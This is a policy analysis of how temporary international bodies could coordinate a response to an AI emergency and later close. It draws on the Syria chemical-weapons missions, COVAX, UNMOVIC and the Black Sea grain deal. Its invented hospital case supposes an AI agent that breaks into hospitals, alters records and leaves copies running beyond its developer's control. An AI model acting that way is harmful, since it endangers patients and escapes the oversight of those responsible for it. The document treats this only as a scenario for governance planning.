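*Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance and then launched an AI for Good Global Commission. Their overlapping mandates do little harm while both only hold discussions. In an emergency, however, two bodies with the same task may give contradictory instructions, or each may wait for the other to act.

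When the same governments belong to both a temporary body and a standing institution, their officials already know one another, which can help. But a government that loses an argument in one body can also try again in the other. According to *Ad hoc crisis response and international organisations*, a research project description, overlapping mandates and membership can lead to cooperation or to competition over who responds first.

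Demands for staff and money are likely to cause trouble first, because a joint team would have to borrow most of its experts. An AI safety institute that lends six of its 30 technical staff loses a fifth of its capacity just when its own government needs advice.

Requests for information overlap too. In the hospital case, the cyber agency, health ministry, data protection authority and police force in each of the three affected countries might all ask for the developer's logs. The developer would then have 12 requests for much the same records before the joint team sends its own.

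Dividing tasks clearly would settle a dispute over mandates, but two bodies could still try to borrow the same engineer, so governments need a separate remedy for each problem.

### Why do governments create overlapping bodies?

Governments sometimes create overlap on purpose. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) studied the international rules on who owns seeds, plant extracts and genetic codes. It found five sets of rules, with no agreement on which took precedence. The paper calls this a "regime complex", a group of partly overlapping institutions that govern the same issue without a hierarchy.

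In disputes over plant genetic resources, developing countries and the United States each took their case to the forum where they were strongest. Developing countries dominated the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which in 1983 declared these resources the common heritage of mankind. The United States wanted stronger patents, so it pursued them in trade negotiations, where it could link them to access to its market. Developing countries then used talks on biodiversity to seek a share of the profits. Governments sometimes deliberately wrote rules in one forum that conflicted with those in another, to force renegotiation.

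Negotiators can try to prevent such clashes with a savings clause, a provision that leaves obligations under another agreement unchanged. Lawyers disagree about how well these clauses work. Without one, governments often adopt vague rules and resolve the conflicts later. For international seed collections, resolving them took about a decade and ended in a new treaty. Responders to an AI emergency cannot wait that long, so governments need to settle the boundaries in the temporary body's mandate.

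Research on ad hoc coalitions gives a less cynical reason for overlap. *Ad hoc coalitions in global governance* (Reykers, Karlsrud et al., 2023) defines these coalitions as autonomous arrangements that states set up at short notice, for a specific task and a limited time. They can be quicker than a large organisation, and their members can choose their partners. *Ad Hoc Coalitions in a Changing Global Order* (Brosig, 2022) presents them as a way of adapting to large organisations' growing inability to agree on important questions. On this view, governments may create a second body because the first has the right mandate but cannot use it.

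AI diplomacy already shows signs of forum shopping. In September 2026 Russia's UN mission warned that Western countries predominate in the Security Council and might impose their approach to AI at the expense of more inclusive specialised forums, according to РАПСИ's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). Two months later, a General Assembly committee approved an AI resolution that Russia had drafted. Western countries opposed it, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik that relies on a Russian diplomat.

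Russia's complaint about the Council may be sincere, but it also favours the General Assembly, where Russia can pass a resolution without Western votes. The United States similarly prefers venues where it has more control, since it rejects global governance of AI at the UN but negotiates directly with China. A written division of labour will not remove these motives, but it can at least make it harder for a government to claim that two bodies have the same job.

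### When is duplication useful?

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that overlapping agencies can make government more reliable, much as a second braking system makes a car safer. If one agency fails, another may still do the job.

A second team investigating an AI incident helps much less if it has no evidence of its own. Suppose each of two teams has a 20% chance of missing an important fact. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But if both teams use records from the same company, and there is a 10% chance that the company left the fact out, the chance that both miss it rises to about 11%, even though each team's overall chance of missing it is still 20%.

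The Hugging Face breach involved both situations. Hugging Face had its own records of the intrusion, while the UN scientific panel seems to have relied on the investigation OpenAI requested.

Duplication is most useful for detecting incidents and checking conclusions, but it is harmful when two bodies give orders or public advice. If one team tells a hospital that its records are safe and another says they are not, the hospital may be worse off than if it had heard from neither. Even a useful second opinion takes up the time of scarce experts, so governments should save it for questions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as whether any copies of a stolen model are still running.

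### Syria: one mission, two institutions

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that countries comply with the treaty banning these weapons. After the chemical attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the treaty. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council set strict deadlines, and later that day the UN Security Council adopted resolution 2118, which called for the rapid destruction of Syria's chemical weapons programme.

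The OPCW had the inspectors, and the UN had the security and logistics staff to get them through a civil war. Their joint advance team of 35 people reached Damascus four days after the resolution. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon then proposed a joint mission of about 100 people in the United Nations' *Letter dated 7 October 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013). He divided the work as follows:

- **The OPCW** led on technical matters. It inspected the sites and verified that Syria had destroyed its weapons and equipment.
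- **The UN** handled security, transport, communications and administration, and coordinated the mission with the Syrian government and opposition groups.
- **Syria** was responsible for the destruction itself. Ban wrote that neither the OPCW nor the UN had a mandate to carry it out.

The Security Council authorised the mission on 11 October. Five days later Ban appointed Sigrid Kaag of the Netherlands as Special Coordinator. She reported to both him and the OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü. Each organisation paid for its own staff and tasks, and their leaders checked that the two trust funds did not pay for the same activities. The Director-General sent monthly progress reports to the OPCW's Executive Council and, through Ban, to the Security Council, as described in the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *Mandate and Timelines*.

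The UN and the OPCW had settled several questions beforehand, which lowered the risk of conflict from having two bosses, two budgets and two governing councils. A 2001 agreement governed their relationship, and a 2011 memorandum put OPCW staff under the UN's security system in the field. The American-Russian plan also meant that the Security Council and the OPCW's Executive Council wanted the same result.

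Syria disabled its declared production equipment by the first major deadline, 1 November 2013. It then missed the deadlines for handing over its chemicals. The last of about 1,300 tonnes left the country on 23 June 2014, a week before the target date for eliminating the whole programme. Other countries supplied the ships and destroyed most of the chemicals abroad, including some aboard an American vessel.

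The OPCW-UN Joint Mission closed on 30 September 2014. It announced on its website that the OPCW's own mission in Syria would continue to deal with the destruction of production facilities. The hand-over was fairly easy because the OPCW had led the technical work from the beginning and already had the inspectors and the records. A temporary body that builds its own expertise has more to transfer when it closes.

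In the United Nations' *Statement attributable to the Spokesman for the Secretary-General* (2014), Ban Ki-moon thanked the staff for eliminating Syria's "declared" programme. Syria's declaration was incomplete. OPCW experts spent years investigating the gaps, and a later joint inquiry found the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack in April 2017. Better coordination would not have solved this problem, because inspectors can verify the destruction of everything a government declares without finding what it has hidden. Similarly, an AI team could confirm that a company had deleted every listed copy of a model, but not that the list was complete.

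This division of labour could work for AI, with one institution examining the model and another dealing with governments, security and transport. But no AI institution has the OPCW's combination of inspectors, nearly universal membership and treaty rights. The AI safety institutes come closest, but they mostly depend on invitations.

### COVID-19: a partnership without a new organisation

The Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator brought health organisations together without merging them. The World Health Organization (WHO), the European Commission, France and the Gates Foundation launched it on 24 April 2020 to speed up the development and fair distribution of vaccines, tests and treatments. It was not a legal entity, so it could not sign contracts or employ anyone. WHO hosted a small coordinating office.

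The partners divided the work into four parts:

- **Vaccines:** the research funder CEPI, the vaccine alliance Gavi and WHO ran COVAX, and UNICEF helped to deliver the doses.
- **Tests:** the diagnostics organisation FIND worked with the Global Fund, which finances health programmes in poorer countries.
- **Treatments:** Unitaid, an agency that improves access to medicines, worked with Wellcome, a British research charity.
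- **Health systems:** the World Bank, the Global Fund and WHO helped countries use the new products.

A council of governments, co-chaired by Norway and South Africa, gave political advice and helped raise money. It could not tell the organisations what to do, because each answered to its own board.

This design let the partners start without negotiating a treaty or recruiting a large staff. They raised roughly $24 billion. COVAX had hoped to deliver about two billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021, but it did not reach its first billion until January 2022 and eventually delivered nearly two billion. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply, and India restricted exports from its largest manufacturer. Better coordination among health agencies would not have given COVAX control over those doses.

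An external evaluation by the consulting firm Open Consultants, published in October 2022, found that the informal model had suited the urgency of the pandemic but that accountability was weak. A donor could ask Gavi about its own work, but nobody was clearly responsible when the partnership as a whole fell short. The evaluation also found that low- and middle-income countries and civil society groups had too little influence, although the partnership existed largely to help those countries.

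The accelerator was fast because each organisation could join without giving up any control, but this also caused the accountability problem. *Ad hoc coalitions* (Hofmann, Karlsrud and Reykers, 2024) describes a related difficulty in peace operations, where existing accountability measures are mostly retrospective and hierarchical. A partnership of equals has no such hierarchy, so it would have to name at the start the person responsible for each promise.

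The partners wound the accelerator down in stages. In October 2022 they published a six-month transition plan, under which they moved most of the work into their regular programmes. COVAX continued until 31 December 2023, after which Gavi kept supplying COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries. The partners had no separate organisation to liquidate, but the emergency arrangement also had no single agreed end date.

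A similar partnership of AI safety institutes, cyber teams and developers could start within days. But a developer might have caused the incident, a conflict of interest that the accelerator mostly avoided because the health agencies had not caused the pandemic. Developers should therefore supply evidence and help with repairs but not vote on the findings.

The evaluators' complaint about inclusion also applies to AI. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports that the Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said at the Security Council's AI meeting in September 2026 that developing countries should not be mere users of technologies designed elsewhere. From the first day, an affected country should have a seat on the group that directs the response, even if it has no AI specialists to send.

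### What keeps a joint response coherent?

The two cases and the UN's Ebola mission offer some evidence on five common arrangements. The evidence is strongest for naming a lead agency for each task, provided that the tasks are narrow. One agency can lead a task such as verifying that Syria has destroyed specific equipment. Giving an agency the lead on health was much less useful in West Africa in 2014, when the epidemic was also closing schools and disrupting food supplies. In an AI incident, governments should assign tasks such as checking hospital records or testing the model, because an agency with the lead "on AI" would constantly have to argue about what that includes.

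Seconded deputies are senior people whom existing institutions lend to the new body's leadership. The UN's own review concluded that the Ebola mission should have had such a deputy from WHO from the start. Deputies are most useful when they can commit people and data without asking headquarters each time, but a small AI institute may have only two or three people senior enough for the role.

A single reporting line is desirable, but the Syrian mission managed without one. Kaag could report to two leaders because they had agreed on who did what. If an AI team reported to both Washington and Beijing, and the two governments disagreed about publishing a finding, the team might stop working. The mandate should include a way to resolve such disagreements, such as letting the team's head publish the finding alongside each government's objections.

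Shared data would be the most valuable tool in many AI incidents. Everyone needs the same list of affected systems, showing when each was last checked and by whom, but not everyone needs to see all the underlying evidence. A shared list can spread a mistake quickly, so responders should be able to correct it and see who changed what.

The cheapest device is a written list of what the body will not do. Ban's statement that neither organisation would destroy Syria's weapons left no doubt about who was responsible. For an AI team, the list might read as follows:

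1. It will not order anyone to switch off a system.
2. It will not investigate crimes or impose fines.
3. It will not set permanent standards for AI models.
4. It will not ask for records that a participating authority already holds and can legally share.
5. It will not give medical or financial advice to the public.

Such a list could also reduce political resistance, particularly in the United States, because it rules out a gradual move into regulation. But responders may follow the list too rigidly when an unexpected problem arises that no institution is responsible for. The governments that created the body should be able to add a task quickly, but only with a written decision and an end date.

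### Who would do what in an AI emergency?

If governments apply the same method to AI, they can give most of the work to existing institutions. The table sets out one possible division:

| Task | Who should lead | What is left for a temporary body |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber containment | National computer emergency teams, working with system owners and cloud providers | Keep one cross-border list of affected systems and compare it with the developer's logs |
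| Health | Health ministries, with advice from WHO | Tell them which AI outputs or altered records are unsafe |
| Financial stability | Central banks and financial supervisors, which can coordinate through the Financial Stability Board | Explain the technical fault and help find other banks that use the same model |
| Policing | National police, with help from Interpol and the cybercrime contact points | Nothing, apart from taking care not to damage evidence |
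| Model testing | AI safety institutes, and the EU AI Office for models on the European market | Arrange a joint check when governments do not trust one another's results |
| Public communication | National authorities | Give all of them the same facts and corrections |

The remaining work is mostly connecting these institutions, so the joint team of 40 in the hospital case would be smaller. If national cyber teams and health ministries could do the work of the 12 members assigned to hospitals, the team would need only 28 people.

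The hardest remaining job is settling conflicts between tasks. Police might want to leave a server running to see who contacts it, while a cyber team wants to disconnect it before the AI agent reaches another hospital. A bank supervisor might want to delay an announcement until the markets close, although customers need to know at once that their accounts are at risk. Each institution would be acting sensibly within its mandate. A temporary body could bring them together within an hour and record the decision, but the authorities with legal power would still have to make it. A sensible default is to put protecting people from immediate danger ahead of the criminal investigation.

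The current overlap is greatest in model testing. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, adopted a standard for benchmarking large AI models in March 2025. According to Stokel-Walker, the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads the effort to turn it into a testing system. The international network of AI safety institutes is also trying to agree on how to measure what models can do. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned at the Security Council that exclusive technology blocs could lead to fragmented standards and incompatible systems.

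In an emergency, the two approaches could produce different verdicts on whether the same model is safe to restart. The temporary body could ask both groups to test the same version of the model and explain any difference, but it should not invent a third test. Some duplicated testing would be justified here, since a shared mistake could let a dangerous system back into hospitals.

### Confidential information and duplicate reports

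Institutions that want to cooperate may be legally barred from sharing what they know. The EU AI Office has to protect companies' confidential information, bank supervisors have their own secrecy rules, and police may not want anyone to discuss an open investigation. The joint team will learn little if each institution sends only what it could publish.

Cyber teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol, which partly solves the problem of sharing sensitive information. The sender labels information with a colour that shows how far the recipient may pass it on. Information marked red stays with the individuals who received it, while information marked clear can go to anyone. The labels are quick and familiar, but they depend on trust and do not override the law, so the team would still need legal permission to receive some records. Companies could partly address this by agreeing in their incident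 reports that a regulator may share the contents with named authorities abroad.

Sometimes investigators can share a conclusion without the evidence behind it. If an agent used a stolen password to break into a hospital in Brazil, the hospital needs the password, the times of the intrusion and a contact who can answer questions, but it doesn't need the developer's internal logs. If the Brazilian government suspects that someone has withheld evidence, however, it will want more than conclusions. An independent expert acceptable to both sides could then inspect the original logs.

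Duplicate reporting is a problem even within one jurisdiction. If an AI agent altered patient records in an EU country, the hospital might have to notify a cyber authority within 24 hours and a data protection authority within 72, and the AI provider might have to report separately under the AI Act. Each rule has its own purpose, so governments can't simply abolish all but one, but they can reduce the work by accepting the same form. The Financial Stability Board published a common format for financial firms' incident reports in 2025. In November of that year, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws.

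A temporary AI body should use copies of these reports instead of creating another form. Sending each urgent report to both the system's owner and the national cyber authority would take the company almost no extra work, and it would protect against delays caused by an unattended inbox, like the one that held up OpenAI's warning about Medicare.

### What should be left to the Security Council?

When the UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, many members said the Council's work should not impinge on other UN agencies that deal with AI, as a former OECD chief of staff recalls in an opinion piece for IPS Journal. Those who briefed the Council included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

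The article argues against this caution, citing the adage that "when everyone is in charge, no one is". It recommends deciding first what an international AI body needs to do, then giving it the necessary expertise and budget. As a precedent, it notes that governments created the International Energy Agency quickly after the oil shocks of the 1970s. However, the agency's founders were industrialised countries with a common interest in securing oil. The United States and China do not yet have a comparable agreement on AI.

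The members' concern is reasonable for most of the tasks in the table. The Security Council has no special knowledge of hospital software, bank supervision or technical standards, and a group of 15 countries is a poor substitute for agencies that almost every country has joined. The Council could still do what it did in Syria, where it backed the OPCW's deadlines, asked for monthly reports and left the inspections to the OPCW.

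However, no UN agency is responsible for a model that has escaped its developer's control, so the Council would not be intruding on another body's work. If its members insist on leaving the subject to the specialised agencies, it may go unaddressed. A short resolution could name a lead institution for each task and ask governments to preserve records and give the joint team access. It could also include a savings clause stating that existing agencies keep their powers.

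The main powers seem to disagree about how much further international measures should go. Fu Cong called for emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, while the American representative wanted international work to focus on sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). At the same meeting, Amodei asked for international reporting of serious safety incidents. The Council discussed new technologies again on 24 November, when Latvia convened a debate on resolving conflicts. At that debate, India asked for responsible use of technology that respects national sovereignty, according to Amar Ujala's *संयुक्त राष्ट्र* (2026).

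China and the United States might both accept a resolution that only assigned tasks and asked for records, because it would not create a regulator.

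## How do temporary bodies end or hand over their work?

Governments that don't want a temporary body to become a regulator by accident will ask when it closes and who could keep it open. Mandates usually set a closing date, but when governments have disagreed about whether the work was finished, the voting rule has mattered more than the date.

### Five kinds of ending

| Ending | What closes the body | How it could close too early | How it could last too long |
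|---|---|---|---|
| Set date | The calendar | The emergency outlasts the mandate | Staff have little reason to finish sooner |
| Measured benchmark | A number, such as days without a new case | The number misses part of the danger | Nobody can ever meet the target |
| Completed task | Somebody certifies that the work is done | The certifier is mistaken or has an interest in closing | Governments keep adding to the task |
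| Political blockage | A government refuses to renew the mandate | Work stops halfway, with no successor | The same government can also block closure |
| Drift into permanence | Nothing | Not a risk | The body goes on after its purpose has gone |

The UN's Ebola mission closed country by country as the epidemic shrank, and the joint mission in Syria closed once the declared chemicals were out of the country. The Y2K centre closed soon after the date it had prepared for. Most of the governments involved agreed that the emergency work was over or that someone else could finish it. Governments had no such agreement about the next three bodies.

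### Syria: investigators stopped at midnight

The Joint Investigative Mechanism had to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The UN and the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, ran it together, as they had run the earlier joint mission. The Security Council created it unanimously in August 2015 and extended it for a year on 17 November 2016, according to UNRCPD's *Security Council Extends Mandate of Mechanism to Identify Perpetrators Using Chemical Weapons* (2016). It needed another resolution to continue after that, and any permanent member could veto one.

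The investigators were due to report by 26 October 2017 on an attack that had killed dozens of people in Khan Sheikhoun. Russia wanted to discuss the report before voting on extending the investigators' mandate, according to Gulf Times' *Russia vetoes inquiry over Syria gas attacks*. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*, the Council voted on 24 October anyway, and Russia vetoed the extension although 11 of the 15 members supported it. In their report two days later, the investigators held the Syrian government responsible for the attack.

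On 16 November, Russia vetoed an American draft, and a rival draft from Bolivia also failed, according to UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*. The next day, Japan proposed extending the mandate by just 30 days. Its ambassador, Koro Bessho, argued that all the Council's members thought the investigators should continue (UN Security Council, 2017). Japan's draft also asked for proposals on the Mechanism's structure and methods within 20 days (United Nations, 2017). Russia vetoed that draft too, and the mandate ran out at midnight.

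The work resumed at the OPCW, where no country has a veto. On 27 June 2018, its members voted 82 to 24 to have its secretariat identify the attackers. The new Investigation and Identification Team published its first report in April 2020, blaming the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. But for 222 days before the vote, no international body had the task of naming those responsible for new attacks. A deadly chlorine attack on Douma took place during that time, and the team did not attribute it until January 2023.

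An AI team whose mandate ran out in the same way would have no equivalent of the OPCW to take over its work.

### Iraq: inspectors with nothing to inspect

The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) had the opposite problem of outlasting its inspections. The Security Council created it in December 1999 to check that Iraq had given up its banned weapons. Its inspectors left in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion, and never returned, but the commission did not close until February 2008. Its mandate had no end date, so closing it took a new resolution, which disagreement among the Council's members delayed.

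According to Security Council Report's *Iraq (UNMOVIC)* (2008), some Council members did not want to end international oversight before Iraq had a legitimate government. The United States and Britain wanted to cite the findings of their own weapons search, but Russia objected that UNMOVIC had not seen the supporting material. Members also disagreed about whether to preserve the inspectors' expertise, perhaps through a roster. While these disputes continued, UNMOVIC had almost nothing left to do but still sent regular reports to the Council.

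On 29 June 2007 the Security Council voted 14–0 to close UNMOVIC, with Russia abstaining (United Nations, 2007). The United States and Britain assured members that all appropriate steps had been taken to eliminate Iraq's illicit weapons. But UNMOVIC's acting head, Demetrius Perricos, warned that more than 350 missile engines might still be in Iraq, along with over 7,900 items that had both civilian and military uses, according to the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Ends UNMOVIC* (2007). No other international inspectors were responsible for Iraq's missiles or biological facilities.

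UNMOVIC's office therefore stayed open for almost five years after its inspections ended, but it closed before anyone independent had finished its task. An AI team could end up in the same position if it lost access to a company's records but its members could not agree to close it. They might eventually close it based only on the company's assurance that every copy of a model was gone.

### The Black Sea: any member could leave

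In July 2022, during Russia's war against Ukraine, the two countries agreed to let ships carry Ukrainian grain through the Black Sea. A Joint Coordination Centre in Istanbul, with officials from Russia, Ukraine, Türkiye and the UN, monitored the arrangement. The agreement ran for 120 days at a time and renewed automatically unless a signatory objected (Cyprus Shipping News, *Turkey, Ukraine, UN say Black Sea grain deal extended*, 2023). The first renewal was routine enough that the Joint Coordination Centre (2022) announced it in the same notice as the departure of three ships.

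The second renewal was harder. Russia, which had already suspended its participation for a few days in the autumn, wanted only 60 days. Ukrainian officials announced a 120-day extension, Russian officials said it was 60 days, and the UN and Türkiye would not say which was right, according to Fastmarkets' *Ukraine officials claim grain deal extended for 120 days*. The extension came on the last possible day, when about 25 million tonnes of food had been shipped to 45 countries under the deal (UN News' *Black Sea Grain Initiative extended on deadline day*).

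In May 2023 Russia agreed to two more months, and in July it refused to continue. The UN's question-and-answer page on the initiative still lists only two renewals, in November and March, which fits the Ukrainian version. The agreement expired on 17 July after exactly three terms of 120 days. Nobody took over the centre's work, although Ukraine opened its own shipping route the following month without Russia's consent.

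Short terms may have made the deal easier for Russia to accept, but they also gave it regular opportunities to make demands. More renewals also raise the chance that one will fail, even if each is likely to succeed. If every renewal has a 5% chance of failing, a body with 120-day terms needs two renewals to last 360 days and has about a 90% chance of getting both (0.95²). With 30-day terms, it needs 11 renewals, and the chance of getting them all falls to about 57% (0.95¹¹). Real renewals are not independent, since an unhappy government may leave however long the term is.

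A majority vote would not have kept the grain centre open either. Its purpose was to secure Russia's cooperation, and without Russia it would have had no ships to inspect. An AI team that gets all its logs from one country would likewise receive no more logs if that country withdrew.

### How long do international organisations last?

Many international organisations end, although people often assume they never do. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) examines 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and finds that 218 of them (39%) no longer existed by 2015. These had lasted 23 years on average, and 22% had lasted less than a decade. Successors had replaced 61, governments had dissolved 58, 48 had fallen into disuse, and 40 had merged with or been absorbed by other organisations. Only four ended because their founding treaty expired.

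*What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) found that wars and other outside shocks were a leading cause of international organisations ending. New organisations, those with few members and those without a central structure were the least likely to survive them. Security organisations were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones.

An organisation can also survive without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. She classed an active organisation as alive if its members traded with one another at least as much as a standard economic model predicted from factors such as their size and distance, and as a "zombie" if they traded less. An organisation was dead if the main yearbook of international organisations left it out or listed it as inactive. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies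 and 10% were dead. Gray found that organisations were more likely to stay alive if they could attract good staff and let them act independently.

Trade is a rough measure of success, because an organisation may do little for trade but become useful in another field. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, turned to peacekeeping. In a more recent policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) is more forgiving of stagnation. She argues that an organisation that merely keeps meeting can preserve legal authority, experience and contacts that become useful when political conditions change.

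These results apply only loosely to small missions. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left out provisional tribunals and bodies created by other organisations, so UNMOVIC and the Joint Investigative Mechanism would not have qualified. She cites earlier research from 1981 to 1992 in which bodies created by other organisations ended at a significantly higher rate. *The Death of Major International Organizations* also finds that governments dissolve minor organisations more often than major ones. A small AI team would therefore probably be easier to close than sceptics fear. But a high death rate among permanent organisations suggests that cooperation failed, whereas a temporary body is supposed to end. The four expiries also don't show that closing dates fail, because most founders never set one.

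*Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2023) examined 26 major organisations that had ended. Other institutions took over all the functions and assets of nine and some of those of another 12, often without any formal succession. Governments dismantled only five completely. This suggests that somebody usually picks up work that is still needed. However, major organisations have more for others to inherit than temporary bodies are likely to have, and in an emergency even a gap that closes within a year could be disastrous.

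### What does somebody have to inherit?

| What remains | What happened at an earlier closure | What an AI team should settle |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The OPCW took up attribution in Syria after a gap of seven months | Which institution takes each task, and from what day |
| Authority | No international body inherited UNMOVIC's right to inspect Iraqi missiles | Which regulator can still make companies keep and share records |
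| Staff | Three of UNMOVIC's support staff stayed for three months after it closed | Who remains available to answer questions |
| Money | UNMOVIC kept $12 million to pay for its closure | A closing budget that the team cannot use for anything else |
| Data | The UN sealed UNMOVIC's sensitive files for decades | Who keeps, opens and deletes each kind of evidence |
| Unresolved claims | A separate UN commission paid compensation for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait until 2022 | Which courts, regulators or insurers will receive the team's factual findings |
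| Lessons | UNMOVIC published more than 1,000 pages after removing sensitive details | A short public version soon, and a full version for responders |

Authority is the hardest thing to transfer, because a temporary body can hand over its files but not powers that governments gave only to it. The OPCW could not automatically inherit the Joint Investigative Mechanism's mandate and needed a vote of its own members. If an AI team relies on a regulator's order to see a company's logs, the regulator should write the order so that the team's successor can use it too.

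Claims can outlast the emergency by decades. The UN Compensation Commission finished deciding claims over the 1990 invasion of Kuwait in 2005, but made its last payment in January 2022. Its governing council had approved a policy for its archives in December 2003, while the staff who had worked on the claims were still there (United Nations, 2007). An AI team should also set its archive policy before its staff leave, because matching a thousand log files to the right hospitals would be much slower afterwards.

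### Who keeps the logs, models and vulnerabilities?

UNMOVIC's archives contained intelligence from governments and information that could help someone build weapons. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 21 November 2007 from the President of the Security Council* (2007) suggested sealing confidential files for 30 years and strictly confidential ones for 60, and reviewing them every five years after that. A three-person committee would consider requests for earlier access, and Council members could object to its recommendations.

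Even so, the staff did not know everything they had. In August 2007, while packing up the New York office, they found containers that an old inventory listed as phosgene, a poison gas. Tests later showed that the substance was a harmless solvent. Long before it closes, an AI team should know which dangerous material it holds.

The companies should keep the original logs, under an order from their national regulator. The team's working copies could go to one sealed archive that all the governments accept. Before it closes, the team would record a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. Sixty years is too long to keep most logs, particularly those with personal data, so a sensible default might be to keep them for five years or until any related court case ends, whichever is later.

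**Model copies.** The developer should keep the exact version of the model involved in the incident, with its settings and surrounding software, for as long as it keeps the logs. If authorities recover a stolen copy from a server, they should delete it in front of experts from at least two countries, unless a court needs it. Keeping one sealed copy as evidence makes it possible to check the findings later, but that copy could also be stolen.

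**Undisclosed vulnerabilities.** For each unfixed weakness, the team should name a national cyber agency to press the software's maker to fix it, and set a date for publishing it. Security researchers commonly allow about 90 days. Some governments may prefer to keep a weakness secret and use it for spying. The mandate can forbid this, but compliance would be hard to verify. Giving every participating government the same list would at least make it harder to hide a weakness the team has found.

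After a temporary body closes, national cyber agencies can watch networks for signs of the same attack, the developer can watch its own platform, and AI safety institutes can test later models for the same behaviour. One of these institutions has to compare what the others find, because weak signals in different countries may otherwise look like unrelated faults.

### When is it over if copies may remain?

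The World Health Organization declares an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case, twice the longest normal incubation period. A stolen AI model has no incubation period and can sit unused for years, so nobody can ever confirm that a benchmark of "no copies exist" has been met.

Governments can instead count quiet days, but how much these mean depends on the monitoring. Suppose one active copy remains, and monitors have a probability *d* of detecting it on any given day. If the days are independent, the chance of missing it for *n* days is

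(1 − d)ⁿ

If d is 5%, the chance of missing the copy for 60 days is about 5%. If d is 1%, the chance is about 55%, so two months without a detection are very little evidence that the copy is gone. If nobody is running the copy, d is zero and waiting does not help. Responders could estimate d for active copies by running a harmless program that imitates the agent and measuring how often the monitors detect it.

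A temporary body should therefore close when standing institutions can manage the remaining risk. That means owners have cleaned the affected systems, authorities can account for every known copy, tested monitoring tools have detected nothing new for a set period, and someone has agreed to keep watching. To avoid a repeat of the dispute over Iraq, this judgement should not be left solely to the developer or its home government.

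### A model closing provision

The following draft is for a team that several governments create by agreement:

1. **Date.** The team closes 90 days after the governments sign its mandate, unless they extend it under paragraph 4.
2. **Benchmark.** The team closes sooner if two experts, neither of them from the developer or its home country, confirm that owners have restored or disconnected every affected system, that authorities can account for every known copy, and that tested monitors have found no new activity for 30 days.
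3. **Successors.** By day 30 of the mandate, the governments name one institution for each continuing task, and it accepts in writing. Until an institution accepts a task, the lead country is responsible for it.
4. **Renewal.** Three-quarters of the governments may extend the mandate by 60 days, at most twice. When the mandate ends, the team has up to 30 further days for hand-over only.
5. **Evidence.** Companies and governments keep the evidence on an agreed list for five years or until related proceedings end, whichever is later. This duty continues after the team closes.

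The extra 30 days would have given the investigators in Syria time to organise their files and brief a successor. The limit of two extensions means the team must close within 240 days, which prevents it from lingering as UNMOVIC did. Paragraph 4 stops one government from ending the work alone, but it would not suit a body created by the Security Council, because the permanent members could still veto any extension that needed a new resolution. The Council could still include the hand-over period when it creates a body.

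### Testing it on the 60 hospitals

In the invented hospital case, the four governments sign the mandate on day 3 of the incident, so the team would normally close on day 93. The last hospital recovers on day 22. If monitors find nothing new after that, the team meets the benchmark on day 52 and closes 41 days early. Closing early saves about $1.7 million for the smaller team of 28, at $1,500 per person per day.

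The three affected countries' cyber agencies take over monitoring hospital networks, and the lead country's investigation authority finishes the final report. The host country's regulator makes the companies keep their records. One of the AI safety institutes agrees to spend another year advising the country that has no institute of its own. Patients and hospitals can use the published findings to claim compensation in court.

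Suppose instead that authorities still cannot account for one known copy of the agent's programs, so the team stays open past day 52. On day 70 a hospital restores an old backup and finds one of the programs running again. The 30-day count restarts, so the team could not meet the benchmark before day 100, a week after its mandate ends. Three of the four governments would have to vote for an extension. If the host government objects because the investigation is embarrassing its companies, the three affected countries can still outvote it.

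But the host could then stop helping the team get new logs, and the team that the other three had extended could study only what it already had. The provision can't prevent this unless the host country makes the companies' duty to share records part of its own law or a binding order before the vote. If the extension failed, the team would still have until day 123 to explain the new finding to the cyber agencies, which could remove the program without the team.

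The benchmark also works badly for an inquiry. In the shorter version of the case, the hospitals recover on day 2 and a few investigators stay to find the cause. The investigators could meet the benchmark on day 32 without knowing why the agent attacked. Governments should list the unfinished inquiry as a task under paragraph 3 and give the successor a deadline for its report.

### Should a temporary body be able to become permanent?

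The strongest precedent for making a temporary body permanent is the UN refugee agency, UNHCR. The General Assembly gave it a three-year mandate from January 1951 and kept renewing it until 2003, when it removed the time limit. Refugees kept needing help, and closing the agency every few years would not have helped them. If serious AI incidents became frequent, dissolving each team would waste the contacts and experience it had gained. Governments might also design a better permanent agency after seeing a temporary one at work.

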